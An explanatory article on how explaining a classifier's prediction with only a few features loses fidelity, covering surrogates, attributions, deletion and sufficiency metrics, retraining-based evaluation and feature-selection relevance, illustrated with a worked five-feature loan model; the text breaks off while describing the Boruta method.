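# Explaining a classifier's prediction with fewer features: what is lost in fidelity

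## What it means to explain a prediction with fewer features

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to a class, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application, or spam or not spam for an email. The description consists of features, which are input variables such as the applicant's income, a word in the email, or a pixel in a photograph. In the notation of *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), a classifier with m features is a function b from a feature space X^m to a target space Y, the set of possible answers. Developers usually train this function on past cases, using an algorithm that adjusts it until its answers match the correct ones, called labels, as closely as possible. The model is the trained classifier whose prediction someone wants to explain.

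Models can have thousands of features. Upstart, a US online lending marketplace, says in its annual report (*Form 10-K*) for 2024 that its personal loan model had 23 variables (features) at the end of 2014 and more than 2,500 ten years later. The count includes variables that Upstart builds from others, such as savings divided by loan amount.

Explanations for human readers are far shorter. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the model's prediction. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare these three items with what she knows about flu.

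### Kinds of explanation

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) classes decision trees, decision lists and risk scores as intrinsic explanations, because these models are simple enough to read directly. For other models, people use post-hoc explanations, which they produce after training without changing the model.

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the decision to refuse one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two may include different features because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters a great deal across the population can have no bearing on a particular case, and vice versa.

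A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier, either near one input (local) or everywhere (global). LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small linear surrogate to the model's outputs on altered copies of a single input. An attribution is a number that represents one feature's share in a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate attributions called Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which features could be added. Surrogates and attributions overlap. Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right, and point out that LIME's linear surrogate also gives a set of attributions, since it has a constant and one number per feature, which together sum to approximately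 the model's output.

Attribution is a narrower term than explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "attribution" only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from features. They use "explanation" to cover examples, rules and counterfactuals (statements of what would have to change for the result to change) as well. They treat interpretability as a property of the model, defined as how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone.

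A model trained on five features cannot run on three, so anyone who wants to know what it does without the other two has to supply values for them. A fill-in rule determines those values. It can use a fixed baseline such as zero or the average, draw values at random from the data, or draw only values that fit the features still present. Random draws can produce people who could not exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Draws that fit avoid this, but they require an estimate of how all the features vary together. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of rule is often the most consequential one in attributions based on Shapley values.

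### Three targets

People pick out small sets of features for different purposes, and a set that serves one purpose can fail at another.

One target to predict is the true label, which for a lender is whether the applicant repays. A set of features is then judged by its accuracy, or how often predictions from those features are correct. This test does not involve the model being explained.

A set of features can instead be used to reproduce the model's output. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, rather than what is true in the world. Researchers measure it in several ways. The simplest, described in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, is to calculate accuracy using the model's predictions in place of the real labels. Accuracy and fidelity differ wherever the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation has to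 reproduce the model's mistakes.

An explanation can also aim to name what the model used, as US lenders' explanations must. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices to credit applicants, a lender that declines someone based on a scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

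A classifier can rely on features that a person would not expect. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A list of theological words would have made more sense as a description of the two subjects, but it would have been wrong about how the classifier made its prediction.

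A surrogate that reproduces a model's output is easily mistaken for a description of what the model used. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate COMPAS, included race among the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate that includes race could match COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. She argues that a good imitation is no evidence that COMPAS uses race, but she does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores it.

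Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even an explanation that agrees with a model on all the data can rest on a different feature. Rudin means fidelity to the model's computation when she writes that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity, since an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model itself. Most fidelity scores test only whether the outputs agree, which is a weaker condition.

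*BELLA* (2023), a paper on local linear explanations, argues that we cannot tell from a single prediction whether the features in the explanation contributed to it, since the model could have made the prediction at random. If similar inputs get similar predictions, the paper says, we may infer that the features they share played a part. This view seems a little too pessimistic for anyone who can query the model. If changing one feature while holding the rest fixed changes a deterministic model's output, the output depended on that feature. An unchanged output does not show that the feature was irrelevant, because it may matter only in combination with others.

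Even within a single method, explaining the model can give a different result from explaining the label. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They deliberately left body mass index (BMI) out of the model. When they computed Shapley values with random draws as the fill-in rule, BMI received no credit. When they used draws that fit the remaining features, BMI received credit because it correlates with features that the model uses. They call the first attributions "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

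Chen and colleagues argue that whether a feature ranking should be true to the model or true to the data depends on what the explanation is for. In a test on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking was true to the model, so a declined applicant would want that ranking. But a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response is not particularly interested in the model. When Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40.

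An accuracy check is therefore poor evidence about explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that sorted numerical features into bins. ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), changed by at most 0.004, but most of the attributions for individual cases changed by more than the explanation method's own noise. The experiment removed no features, so it does not show what is lost by dropping one.

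### Where features drop out

Features can disappear at four points, and the loss has a different character at each.

The earliest time to remove features is before training. Data scientists call this feature selection, and when they tune it for accuracy, they keep the features that best predict the label. They can drop irrelevant features without losing information about the label. They can also drop redundant features, whose information about the label is already provided by certain other features. A model trained on the remaining features never had the others, so an explanation of that model loses no fidelity by omitting them. Fidelity can suffer when someone uses the selected features to explain a different model that was trained on the full set.

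Fitting a surrogate can also remove features. For text, LIME fits a surrogate in which at most K words have nonzero weights. The words it drops may have mattered to the model. The remaining weights belong to the surrogate, so they describe the model only to the extent that the surrogate imitates it accurately. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends checking how accurately the surrogate mimics the model near the input.

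An attribution method such as SHAP gives every feature a number, and someone then sorts the list and shows only the top few. The calculation included the omitted features, but the reader doesn't see them, and the numbers shown no longer add up to the output. Lenders do something similar. In one method the CFPB accepts, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The lender then reports those factors, but need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant.

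The last possibility is to search for a sufficient subset, a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, or preserve it with a stated probability as the others vary. If income and credit history alone guarantee approval, the search can stop there. The sufficiency error, which some papers call relevance error, is the probability that the prediction changes when the features in the subset stay fixed and the others vary. A sufficient subset may omit a feature that the model used, because the search shows only that the prediction did not need it.

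For any of these explanations, the explanation size, k, is the number of features that it names.

### A loan model with five features

A small example makes it possible to compare these methods by hand. A lender's model has five yes/no features and gives each a weight:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, income | 4 | yes | yes |
| B, low debt | 2 | yes | no |
| C, long credit history | 2 | yes | yes |
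| D, stable job | 1 | yes | no |
| E, savings | 1 | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **10** | **6** |

The score is 4A + 2B + 2C + D + E, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The model approves an application when the score is at least 6. Applicant 1 scores more than 6 and Applicant 2 scores exactly 6, so both get their loans.

Half of all applicants have each feature, and the features are independent, so knowing that someone has savings tells you nothing about their income or debts. Real applicants are not like this, but the assumption simplifies the example because drawing the removed features at random is then the same as drawing them to fit the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey note that, in general, the two agree only under independence. Using a fixed baseline can still give a different answer. The example specifies the model's rule completely, so anyone can check an explanation against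 it. It does not specify which applicants would repay.

### Why people want short explanations

A person can easily read five weights, but not 2,500. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that users can't reasonably be expected to comprehend a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to it, even if they can inspect every weight. Psychologists' estimates of how many items a person can handle at once support this. For credit refusals, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

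The same CFPB commentary forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. This is not hard with a model like the one in the example, but if a refusal comes from twenty factors of about equal weight, a short list cannot be complete, and the lender has to decide which of the twenty count as principal. *BELLA* also treats simplicity, meaning few features, as a separate aim from fidelity, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

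A short explanation of the loan model might name only income and credit history. It would omit low debt, a stable job and savings, which together carry 4 of the 10 points. How much of the model's behavior does the reader then miss, and why can a set of features be enough to predict the label but omit others the model relied on?

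## How the loss of fidelity is measured

Researchers have no agreed way to score an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. Four families matter most for explanations that name only a few features: agreement between a surrogate and the model, sufficiency, deletion, and infidelity. The same explanation can score very differently across these families. An example is the shortest possible explanation of an approval by the loan model, the single word "income".

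In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and S is the set of features in the explanation.

### Agreement with the model

The simplest measure is how often a surrogate g matches the model:

agreement = P(g(z) = f(z))

where z is an input drawn at random from some population. If the outputs are scores or probabilities, evaluators can use the squared error instead:

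squared error = E(w(z) · (g(z) − f(z))²)

E is the average over the draws, and w(z) is the weight on z. A global surrogate can weight all inputs equally, while a local one gives more weight to inputs near x. LIME minimises a locally weighted error.

The surrogate for the explanation "income" is the rule "approve if the applicant has income". The five yes/no features have 32 possible combinations, all equally common. The model approves 13 of the 16 combinations with income and only one of the 16 without it, the one with all four other features. The rule therefore matches the model on 13 + 15 = 28 of the 32 combinations, or 87.5%. That is a good score for one feature, given that a rule declining everybody would match on 56%.

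### Keeping the named features or deleting them

Sufficiency is one minus the sufficiency error, or the probability that a prediction survives when only the named features stay fixed:

sufficiency = P(f(x_S, Z) = f(x))

Here x_S stands for the values of the named features, and Z for the values the fill-in rule supplies for the rest. For Applicant 1, the evaluator holds income at "yes" and draws the other four features at random. The model approves 13 of the 16 combinations, so the sufficiency is 13/16, or about 81%.

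Deletion works the other way round. The evaluator removes the named features, keeps everything else, and records the change in output:

deletion effect = f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

Researchers who study text classifiers usually measure fidelity by how far the model's probability for the class it first predicted drops when words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the words named in the explanation are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

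Removing Applicant 1's income lowers the score from 10 to 6. The model still approves the loan, so the deletion effect on the decision is zero.

The same one-word explanation thus matches the model on 87.5% of applicants, preserves this approval 81% of the time, and names a feature whose removal does not change the decision. All three results are correct. Applicant 1 has four points to spare, and no feature is worth more than four, so every one-feature explanation of this approval would get zero for deletion. Applicant 2 has no points to spare, so deleting income lowers the score from 6 to 2 and reverses the decision, although agreement and sufficiency are the same for both applicants.

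### Infidelity and a cheaper substitute

The word "income" on its own has no infidelity score, because infidelity applies to attributions, which are numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

infidelity = E((I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²)

Φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input. The product I · Φ is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the rest of the formula is the actual change. A lower value is better, and zero means that the attributions predict every tested change exactly.

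The evaluator chooses which changes to test, and this choice can greatly affect the measured infidelity. Let f be the loan model's score, and suppose the only change tested is setting all five of Applicant 1's features to "no", which lowers the score by 10. Any five attributions that add up to 10 predict this drop exactly, so an explanation that gives all 10 points to income has zero infidelity, and so does one that gives all 10 to savings. If the evaluator instead removes random subsets of the features, with each feature having a 50% chance of removal, the infidelity is 11.5 for the income explanation, 26.5 for the savings explanation, and zero for the model's true weights.

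Yeh and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If the test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best-scoring explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, the best-scoring explanation is occlusion, which credits each feature with the change in output caused by removing it. If the test perturbs subsets of features drawn from a particular distribution, it is the Shapley value. The choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which explanation method scores best.

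Infidelity is also slow to compute, since the average needs many random changes. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, proposed a substitute based on deletion. The evaluator replaces features with their averages one after another, in order of attribution, and multiplies each change in output by two signs:

DPC step = sign(attribution) × sign(change in the feature) × change in output

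The signs are included because some attributions, such as gradients, describe the effect of increasing a feature, whereas deleting a feature can raise or lower its value. Suppose a higher income raises an applicant's score, and this applicant earns less than average. Replacing their income with the average then raises the score. An ordinary deletion measure counts this rise against the explanation, even though the explanation correctly gave income a positive attribution.

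Iselborn and colleagues tested Directed Prediction Change on credit records and on images of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each. The 4,744 distinct explanations they report are settings of seven explanation methods, mostly LIME, not explanations of 4,744 predictions. On the skin-image network, the measure needed 40 model evaluations, compared with 640 for infidelity, and the median speedup was about tenfold. It also gives the same result every time because it involves no sampling.

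Directed Prediction Change may not measure the same thing as infidelity. A good explanation has low infidelity and high Directed Prediction Change, so the two measures agree when their correlation is negative. For methods other than LIME, the correlations ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. For LIME they were −0.83 and −0.64 on two of the models, −0.07 on a third, and +0.70 on the credit network, where the two measures ranked LIME's settings in nearly opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to outliers and the narrow spread of the infidelity scores, and count the result in favour of their own measure. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. Better evidence for their measure comes from the linear models, where the gradient is known to be a correct local explanation. The gradient scored barely above random attributions under ordinary deletion but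 well above them under the directed version.

The two measures also treat omitted features differently. Leaving a feature out of an explanation in effect sets its attribution to zero. Infidelity then counts any change in the output that the feature causes as an error. Directed Prediction Change uses the sign of the attribution, which is zero for an omitted feature, so that feature's step adds nothing to the score, however much the output changes.

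### How the fill-in rule changes the score

Sufficiency and deletion both depend on the fill-in rule. The example so far has used random draws for sufficiency and a plain "no" for deletion. Other choices give other results:

| Values for absent features | Keep only income | Delete income, Applicant 1 | Delete income, Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "no" | declined (score 4) | approved (score 6) | declined (score 2) |
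| All average (0.5) | approved (score 7) | approved (score 8) | declined (score 4) |
| Random draws | approved 13 times in 16 | always approved | approved half the time |

Income is sufficient for approval when the baseline is the average, but not when it is "no". The model and the explanation are the same in both cases, so a sufficiency score means little unless it is reported with the fill-in rule.

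For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove a word: deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder, replacing its internal representation with zeros, stopping the model from attending to it, and averaging over plausible replacements suggested by a language model. The last method took more than ten times as long as the others.

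### Inputs unlike the training data

A second problem with the average row in the table is that it uses a value of 0.5 for "stable job", which no real applicant can have. The loan model can handle 0.5 because its rule is simple arithmetic. But a trained network has learned only from real examples, and its output may be more or less arbitrary on an input unlike any of them, called an out-of-distribution input.

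A large drop in accuracy after deletion may show only that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.7% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

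Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, the evaluator removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. Accuracy should fall more steeply for a better method. They tested ROAR on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, using a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a useless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

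When Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to real images, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. This is weaker evidence about explanations than it looks, because ROAR retrains the network after removing features, and the retrained network is not the one whose predictions needed explaining. As they acknowledge, accuracy may also stay high because another feature carries the same information as the removed one. The original network may have relied entirely on the removed feature, while the retrained network learns to use the other one.

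Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, base their main criticism of ROAR on this distinction. They argue that ROAR tests whether an explanation has found all the information about the label in the data, whereas an attribution is meant to find what the model used. They also point out that features with negative attributions, which count as evidence for some other class, are ranked last and so are not removed. The retrained network can learn from these features, which keeps its accuracy high. In their own tests with 90% of features removed, three gradient-based methods looked worse than random under ROAR.

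Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and adjusting only the network's last layer instead of retraining all of it. With this scheme, integrated gradients outperformed the other two methods on all three small image datasets. They take this as a sign that the scheme works, since there are theoretical reasons to prefer integrated gradients. The reasoning is slightly circular, and on one larger network integrated gradients did hardly better than random. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both the original protocol, ROAR, and a successor, ROAD, have a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

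Researchers can also train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers, which lowered accuracy by an average of about 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On film-review sentences, an ordinary model's probability for its original answer fell by 2.0 points when it was left with only the words LIME had picked. For a model also trained on masked text, it fell by 5.9 points. The comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations also got worse, from 52.4 to 45.8. These scores come from different models, so the change is not purely a correction of the measure, but it suggests that scores from ordinary models can make short explanations look more faithful than they are.

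### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, keep the idea of adapting the model but drop the retraining for each explanation method. They start from two scores:

removal score = accuracy on full inputs − accuracy with the named features removed

keeping score = accuracy on full inputs − accuracy with only the named features kept

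Accuracy here means agreement with the true label, so on inputs the model gets wrong, these scores do not measure fidelity in the strict sense and can be negative.

F-Fidelity changes the procedure in two ways. First, the evaluator makes a copy of the model and trains it a little further on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to 10% of each input by default. The evaluator chooses the parts at random because, when an explanation method determines which pixels are removed, as in ROAR, the shape of the gap can itself reveal the class. Second, when scoring an explanation, the evaluator removes only a random half of the named features, never more than 10% of the whole input, and averages the results over 50 such draws. This keeps the gaps within the sizes used to train the copy. The same copy is used for every explanation method, and comparing two methods on one image dataset took 4,026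 seconds, versus 7,378 with ROAR.

The extra training works for images. Zheng and colleagues report that when they blacked out 10% of the pixels in images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, the original network's accuracy fell from 73% to 42%, while the copy's stayed at 73%.

To test the measure, they mixed increasing amounts of random noise into a reasonable explanation method, which gave six versions in a known order from best to worst. The table shows how well the removal score recovered this order on two image datasets, for two explanation methods. A value of −1 means the right order, and +1 means exactly the reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier measure that also removes random portions but involves no extra training.

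| Measure | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, GradCAM | Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | +0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | +0.99 | −0.83 | +0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | +0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the second column, plain removal and ROAR rated noisier explanations as better. F-Fidelity did best overall, although R-Fidelity did equally well in three of the four columns, so partial removal accounts for much of the gain. On the keeping score, all four measures recovered the order perfectly. For text, plain removal was close to perfect. Missing words affected the text models much less, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler measures there.

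Heavier masking during the extra training makes the copy better at handling missing features, but the copy then agrees less often with the original model. In a network for detecting boiler faults, for example, the copy's accuracy on complete inputs rose from 82% to 86%. Such a change is a problem when measuring fidelity, even if it improves the classifier, because the copy's score is evidence about the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

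Zheng and colleagues also claim that F-Fidelity can recover the true explanation size. They compute the removal score for longer and longer lists of features. While the list contains only important features, a longer list means that more of them are removed, and the score rises. Once the list also includes unimportant features, the cap on removals keeps the number removed constant, so fewer important features are removed and the score falls. The list length at which the score stops rising or starts to fall marks the size of the most influential group.

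The proof relies on strong assumptions. The features must fall into tiers of equal influence, the explanation method must rank them correctly, and the copy must be robust to the gaps. One more feature from a higher tier must also outweigh any number from lower tiers. Even the loan model breaks this last condition, since income is worth 4 points and the other four features together are worth 6. In an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, where the digit filled between 10% and 25% of the picture, the curves changed direction around the right places, but gradually rather than sharply. However, the experiment took the size of the digit as the "true" size. A network might recognise a digit from part of it, so the experiment does not establish how many pixels the network used.

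### A flat deletion curve

Curves of this kind are easy to misread, as an audit of explanations for a food-security model in Madagascar illustrates. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, had 253 records with 83 features, and trained several classifiers to predict which of four levels of malnutrition applied. For 30 test cases, they replaced the k highest-ranked features with their averages and calculated

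F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

The denominator also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, the result was about 0.62 whether 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features were removed. Whether SHAP or LIME had ranked the features made no real difference.

By the formula, a score of 1 means that removing the features changed nothing, and 0.62 means that the output changed by an average of 38%. The paper's text has the scale backwards, treating values near 1 as a sign that the removed features matter. This error affects its conclusions. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6%, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. SHAP's features were more influential, but the audit's overall Trust Score, which rewards a high F_k, ranks LIME higher.

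Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat curve to overconfidence. XGBoost's outputs were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and they argue that removing features then shifts the output by a roughly constant fraction, whichever features are removed. This may be right, but a more restrained version of XGBoost had almost the same flat curve, at about 0.71. A very good explanation would also produce a flat curve. If the prediction depended only on the top three features, removing them would cause the whole change, and removing the other 79 would add nothing. Alternatively, removing any three features might have had the same effect, in which case the ranking is worthless. In some of the XGBoost cases, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, so its "top three" there meant nothing. Removing three features at random would help distinguish these possibilities, but the audit compares SHAP and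 LIME only with each other.

The flat part of the curve does not show that the model ignored the later features in any of these cases. Applicant 2 has income, a long credit history and exactly enough points for approval. If income is deleted, the model declines the loan. Deleting credit history as well doesn't change that decision, so the curve is flat after the first deletion. Credit history looks irrelevant only because income was deleted first, since deleting credit history alone would also have made the model decline the loan.

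### Why a matching decision can leave features out

The loan model can illustrate Lakkaraju and Bastani's point that an explanation may agree with a model on all the data and still rest on a different feature. Suppose that in one town, the applicants with the required income are exactly those with low debt. These applicants get 6 points from the two features, which is enough to reach the threshold, while the others can score at most 4, which is not. The rules "approve if income" and "approve if low debt" then both agree with the model on every applicant in town. Each rule has perfect fidelity by this measure, although it uses only one of the five features for which the model gives points.

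Deletion may not help either. If the fill-in rule draws only values that fit the remaining features, then when an evaluator removes income from an applicant with low debt, the rule fills in the same income again. The decision never changes, so income appears to have no effect. Retraining has the same problem, since a new model could use low debt in place of income. To detect the 4 points that income adds, the evaluator has to test an applicant with low debt and no income, and the town has no such person. Testing an invented applicant is harmless for the loan model, because its rule is known, but for a neural network it means relying on the model's response to an input unlike anything in its training data.

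The omission starts to matter when the town's residents change. If someone moves in with low debt but without the required income, the rule "approve if low debt" predicts approval, but the model will reject the application unless the newcomer also has a long credit history, a stable job and savings.

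## Why features selected for accuracy can miss what the model uses

In the town where high income and low debt always go together, a data scientist predicting who will repay needs only one of the two features, so she is right to drop the other. But the lender's model may still give points for the dropped feature. She doesn't check for this, because she compares features with the label and not with the lender's model.

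### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Data scientists select features in three main ways. A filter scores features before anyone trains a model, for example by how strongly each one correlates with the label, and keeps those with the highest scores. A wrapper trains a model on each of several subsets of the features and keeps the subset whose model does best on cases held back from training. An embedded method selects features during training, for instance with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

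Dropping features can make a model much more accurate. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives an example in which C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, was run on an artificial problem with three irrelevant features. The resulting tree had an error rate of 24.3%, and five of its 15 internal nodes tested irrelevant features. With only the three relevant features, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

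Selecting the fewest features that predict the label can also give absurd results. One filter, FOCUS, searches for the smallest set of features that determines the label throughout the training data. Kohavi and John point out that if a table of patients includes social security numbers, FOCUS will select only the social security number. The number is unique to each patient, so it determines every diagnosis in the table. But it is useless for diagnosing a new patient, and it doesn't describe a model that makes its diagnoses from age and blood pressure.

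### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John define two degrees of relevance to the label. Both refer to the Bayes classifier, the most accurate rule possible given exact knowledge of how features and labels vary together. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the Bayes classifier less accurate. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone does no harm, but adding it to some smaller set of features makes the classifier more accurate. Any other feature is irrelevant.

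The formal definitions use probabilities. Let Y be the label, X the feature in question and R all the other features:

strongly relevant: p(Y | X, R) ≠ p(Y | R)

weakly relevant: p(Y | X, R) = p(Y | R), but p(Y | X, S) ≠ p(Y | S) for some subset S of R

Kohavi and John illustrate this with five yes/no features. The label is "yes" when exactly one of X1 and X2 is "yes". X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because either can replace the other. X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

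Someone selecting features for this problem will keep X1 and either X2 or X4. A model trained on all five features could have learned its rule from X1 and X2, from X1 and X4, or from all three. If the selection keeps X1 and X2 but the model uses X1 and X4, the selected features still predict every label correctly and match the model's output every time, even though the model doesn't use X2.

### The smallest set and the full set

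*Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) separates two problems that people often treat as one. The minimal-optimal problem is to find the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification, which is what someone designing a cheap diagnostic test needs. The all-relevant problem is to find every feature that is strongly or weakly relevant, as biologists must when they look for all the genes involved in a disease.

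Nilsson and colleagues prove that the minimal-optimal set contains only strongly relevant features under two mild conditions: every combination of feature values is possible, and exact ties between the classes have probability zero. If changing X alone changes the Bayes classifier's answer, then, ties aside, the probability of the label must depend on X even when all the other features are known, which is the definition of strong relevance. Changing a weakly relevant feature alone never changes the answer, so such a feature is never in the set. A method that solves the minimal-optimal problem therefore discards redundant features by design.

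Leaving out redundant features can make a classifier more accurate. Nilsson and colleagues simulated ten features in five pairs. The first feature in each pair was the label plus noise, and the second was a noisy copy of the first. All ten correlate with the label, but the Bayes classifier uses only the sum of the five originals, which form the minimal-optimal set. Support vector machines, a common type of classifier, had higher error with the copies included when trained on 10 to 100 examples. But a classifier trained on all ten features with so few examples will usually give the copies some weight, so it relies on features that the minimal-optimal set leaves out.

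The conditions fail in the town where income and low debt coincide, because some combinations of features never occur. Neither feature is strongly relevant there, since each can replace the other. The smallest set is therefore not unique, and which of the two features it contains is arbitrary.

Even a strongly relevant feature can be missing from the minimal-optimal set. Suppose 95% of applicants with savings repay and 80% of those without savings do, whatever their other features. Savings are strongly relevant by the formal definition because they change the probability of repayment. But the best guess is "will repay" in both cases, so dropping savings does not reduce accuracy. Nilsson and colleagues use a similar example to correct Kohavi and John, who had written that a Bayes classifier must use every strongly relevant feature. A model that sets interest rates from the probability of repayment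 could depend heavily on savings, but someone who selected features by counting correct guesses would not discover this.

Nilsson and colleagues also define relevance to a classifier, as opposed to relevance to the label. A feature is relevant to a classifier if replacing its value with a fresh random draw, while leaving the other features unchanged, has a nonzero probability of changing the classifier's output. The minimal-optimal set consists of the features relevant to the Bayes classifier. To explain a lender's decision, we need the features relevant to the lender's model, which is almost never the Bayes classifier.

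### When the best predictor displaces the causes

Mnich and Rudnicki (2018), in *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search*, describe an imaginary case from genetics. Three genes, a, b and c, repress a fourth gene, D, when all three become slightly more active at once. D produces the effect being studied. The same increase switches on gene E, whose activity changes by orders of magnitude but has nothing to do with the effect.

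The researchers want to predict the activity of D from the other genes. E is the best predictor because its signal is huge, while the signals of a, b and c are small and may be lost in measurement noise. The optimal set therefore contains only E and omits a, b and c, the three genes that drive the effect. A researcher who used this set to find the mechanism would study the wrong gene.

The gene example is about causes in the world, but the same displacement can occur when explaining a model. A classifier might learn its rule from a, b and c, perhaps because its training data came from a laboratory that did not measure E. In a later dataset, E could still be the best single predictor of the label, even though the classifier never used it.

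Simulations suggest that such omissions are common. In *Evaluating Feature Selection for SVMs in High Dimensions*, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues tested five selection methods on simulated data with up to 5,000 features. They knew which features were relevant, and only half of those were needed for optimal classification. Three of the methods, all of which try to minimise classification error in some form, recovered a larger share of the needed features than of all the relevant ones. None of the five methods improved the support vector machine's accuracy in these simulations.

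### Boruta and the search for all relevant features

Some methods do aim for the full set. Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki (2011), in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, describe and test, compares each real feature with features that cannot be relevant. It works as follows:

1. Copy the features and shuffle each copy's values between cases. These copies, known as shadow features, have realistic values but no connection to the label.
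2. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the real and shadow features together.
3. Record the importance that the forest gives to each feature, and check which real features score higher than the best shadow feature.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and keep the features that beat the best shadow more often than chance would explain.

A random forest suits this purpose because each tree uses a different part of the data and features, so a redundant feature can be useful in trees that lack its stronger substitutes.

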